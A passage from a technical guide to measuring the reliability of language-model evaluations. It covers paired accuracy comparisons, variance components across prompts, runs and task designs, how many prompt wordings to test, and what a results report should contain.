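A paired comparison of right and wrong answers depends only on the cases whose result changes. Suppose casual wording turns 12 of the 100 decisions from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If wording had no effect on accuracy, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The 8-point drop in accuracy is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

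Pairing helps most when the two systems usually give the same answers. Piccolo and colleagues compared GPT-6 Luna with another OpenAI service that runs on the same model, and their 90% interval for the difference was 1.2 points wide. They also compared untrained systems with specially trained ones on the same texts. Those systems agreed with each other far less often, and the intervals were 4.5 to 5.8 points wide.

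The two sides of a comparison should also use the same variants. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using half of its prompt versions on one side and the other half on the other, so any winner would be a false positive. When they averaged over prompts with and without solved examples, their test produced a winner in 18.7% of the comparisons. When they required a significant result in the same direction in both settings, it still produced one in 3.6%. Adding questions cannot remove this error, because it comes from the prompts.

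### Variance components

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, divides the variation within a case by source, whereas the design effect treats it as one quantity. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that rate learners' writing. The sources of variation, such as the prompt, the model or the run, are called facets. A first study estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A second calculation, the decision study, uses those estimates to predict how precise a test would be with other numbers of prompts, models and runs.

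Runs are nested within prompts, so run 1 of one prompt has no connection with run 1 of another. Prompts are crossed with cases, because every case appears with every prompt. If a prompt makes the model too strict, it does so in every run, so repeating the prompt a hundred times gives a more precise estimate of the model's strictness under that prompt but doesn't correct it.

Suppose the shop uses the same V styles of wording for all N requests and runs each combination R times. The variance of its accuracy estimate is:

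C/N + W/V + I/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R)

- C is the variance between requests.
- W is the variance between wordings that affect all requests alike, for example because one style makes the model generally stricter.
- I is the variance from wordings that affect only particular requests.
- E is run-to-run variance.

If C = 0.096, W = 0.0004, I = 0.0436 and E = 0.02, accuracy stays at 80% and the correlation at 0.6, and scores vary by 2 points between wordings.

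| Requests | Wordings | Runs | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |

Nine thousand extra runs add almost no precision here. New requests help a great deal, but only up to a point. An estimate from 1,000 requests in one wording is less precise than one from 500 requests in two, because the error from using a single wording affects every request. The earlier table did not show this limit because it assumed that each case had its own randomly drawn wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends getting real values for the four components from a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in use. The results depend on which prompts go into the pilot,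 so they are more useful as a guide to where the variation lies than as an exact prescription.

The theory can also measure how well a test identifies the cases a model finds hard. For this purpose, Li and Ni define reliability as the share of the variation between questions that would reappear with another version of the prompt. This is the measurement-theory sense of the word. With one prompt version, the reliability was at most 0.65 for any of their 15 models, so a single wrong answer is a poor indication that a question is hard for the model. Averaging over k versions gives a reliability of:

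k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one version. In the best case, r = 0.65 and five versions give 3.25 / 3.6, or about 0.90. A model with r = 0.3 would reach only 0.68 with five versions and would need about 21 to reach 0.90.

The denominator of this fraction is again the design effect. When a model's results on variants of a case are highly correlated, a second variant adds little to the estimate of overall accuracy, but each variant shows more about that case. A shop should therefore collect more requests if it wants to know how accurate its model is, or test several variants of each request if it wants to find the ones the model can't handle.

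### When runs agree and task designs do not

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, notes that adding questions does nothing if the inconsistency comes from disagreement between graders. The largest source of variation determines the remedy, and exact repeats alone can miss it. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, show how badly. They had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The definitions stayed the same, but the researchers used 12 task designs, which differed in three ways:

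- The model gave both labels in one reply, in either order, or answered two separate questions.
- It received one tweet at a time or six together.
- It gave only the labels or added a confidence score.

None of these choices should affect whether a tweet is offensive. Each model labelled every tweet three times in every design, which produced about 756,000 labels of each kind.

Three runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, while the median between designs was 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. A researcher who had only repeated one design three times would have found the labels highly consistent and had no sign that they varied between designs.

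Reiter and colleagues then calculated how uncertain an estimate of that share became as they added each source of variation. The table gives the 95% margin of error.

| Sources included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Also run-to-run variation | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Also task design | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

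They summarise the last row by saying the total variance is 77 and 111 times the sampling variance, and call these ratios design effects. The ratios include variance from the choice of model and task, so they are not comparable with the 6.4 in the earlier example. A user who has already chosen a model can ignore the last row. About 56 to 59% of the variance in individual labels lay between tweets, so the correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example is realistic for a task like this.

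No general correction would work for all the models, because the same change affected them differently. Showing six tweets at once raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. People's labels also varied with the design of the task, though somewhat less. Across five versions of a questionnaire about the same tweets, the standard deviation of the share that people labelled offensive was 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 for the models in the six designs without confidence scores. For hate speech, the figures were 2.7 and 5.1. This comparison is approximate, because the questionnaires and the prompts did not vary in the same ways.

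A rule that makes a model stricter with every tweet distorts a comparison between groups less than it distorts an overall percentage, provided it affects both groups equally. Reiter and colleagues advise testing that assumption. They recommend at least comparing two reasonable designs on the same items with the same model, which can reveal a problem but cannot measure its full size. They kept the wording of the instructions fixed in their study, so rewording could add further variation.

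### Choosing the number of wordings

A tester who wants an average over wordings needs to know how many to use. Lior and colleagues propose a method:

1. Choose an acceptable error and how often the estimate must meet it. They suggest 1 percentage point, at least 90% of the time.
2. Define the prompt changes that preserve the meaning, such as different instructions, answer formats or solved examples.
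3. Run one inexpensive model on a large random sample of prompt versions (they used 100) and treat its average over all of them as the true value. Then draw many smaller subsets and find the smallest size at which the subset averages are close enough to the full average. The same must hold for the variance.
4. Draw that many versions at random, run every model on them, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

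Lior and colleagues tried this with five leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The models' scores often overlapped so much that someone could have chosen a prompt to support almost any ranking. The number of versions needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that a number that is enough for a cheap model should also be enough for an expensive one, at least within the same family.

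The method can underestimate the number of wordings needed when scores vary a lot. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings, estimating the average to within 1 point 95% of the time takes (1.96 × 5 / 1)², or about 96 wordings. But with a reference sample of only 100, the method would stop at about 50, because a subset of that size already contains half of the prompts that define the "true" average and so will look accurate enough. A tester who gets a result that large should use the formula or a bigger reference sample. For a steadier model, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the formula gives seven wordings.

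This calculation also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of cases. An average over 100 requests can be within 1 point of the model's accuracy on all wordings of those requests and still be 6 points away from its accuracy on next month's requests.

### What to report

Reiter and colleagues ask researchers to record the exact set-up of the model and the task, and Piccolo and colleagues plan to release every individual answer so that others can recalculate their results. For a test of variants, a useful report contains:

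- the decision, its possible values and the rule for reading it from a reply
- the list of changes, the expected effect of each, and how the tester drew and checked the variants
- the full prompts, the model version, the settings and the dates
- the number of cases, variants per case and exact repeats
- average accuracy, all-variant accuracy and decision stability, side by side
- the flip rates for rewordings and for exact repeats, with the direction of the changes
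- separate results for same-answer, changed-answer and stress variants
- the share of stable decisions that were right, and the number of cases that were wrong on every variant
- margins of error that treat the case as the unit
- every departure from the plan, and the individual answers
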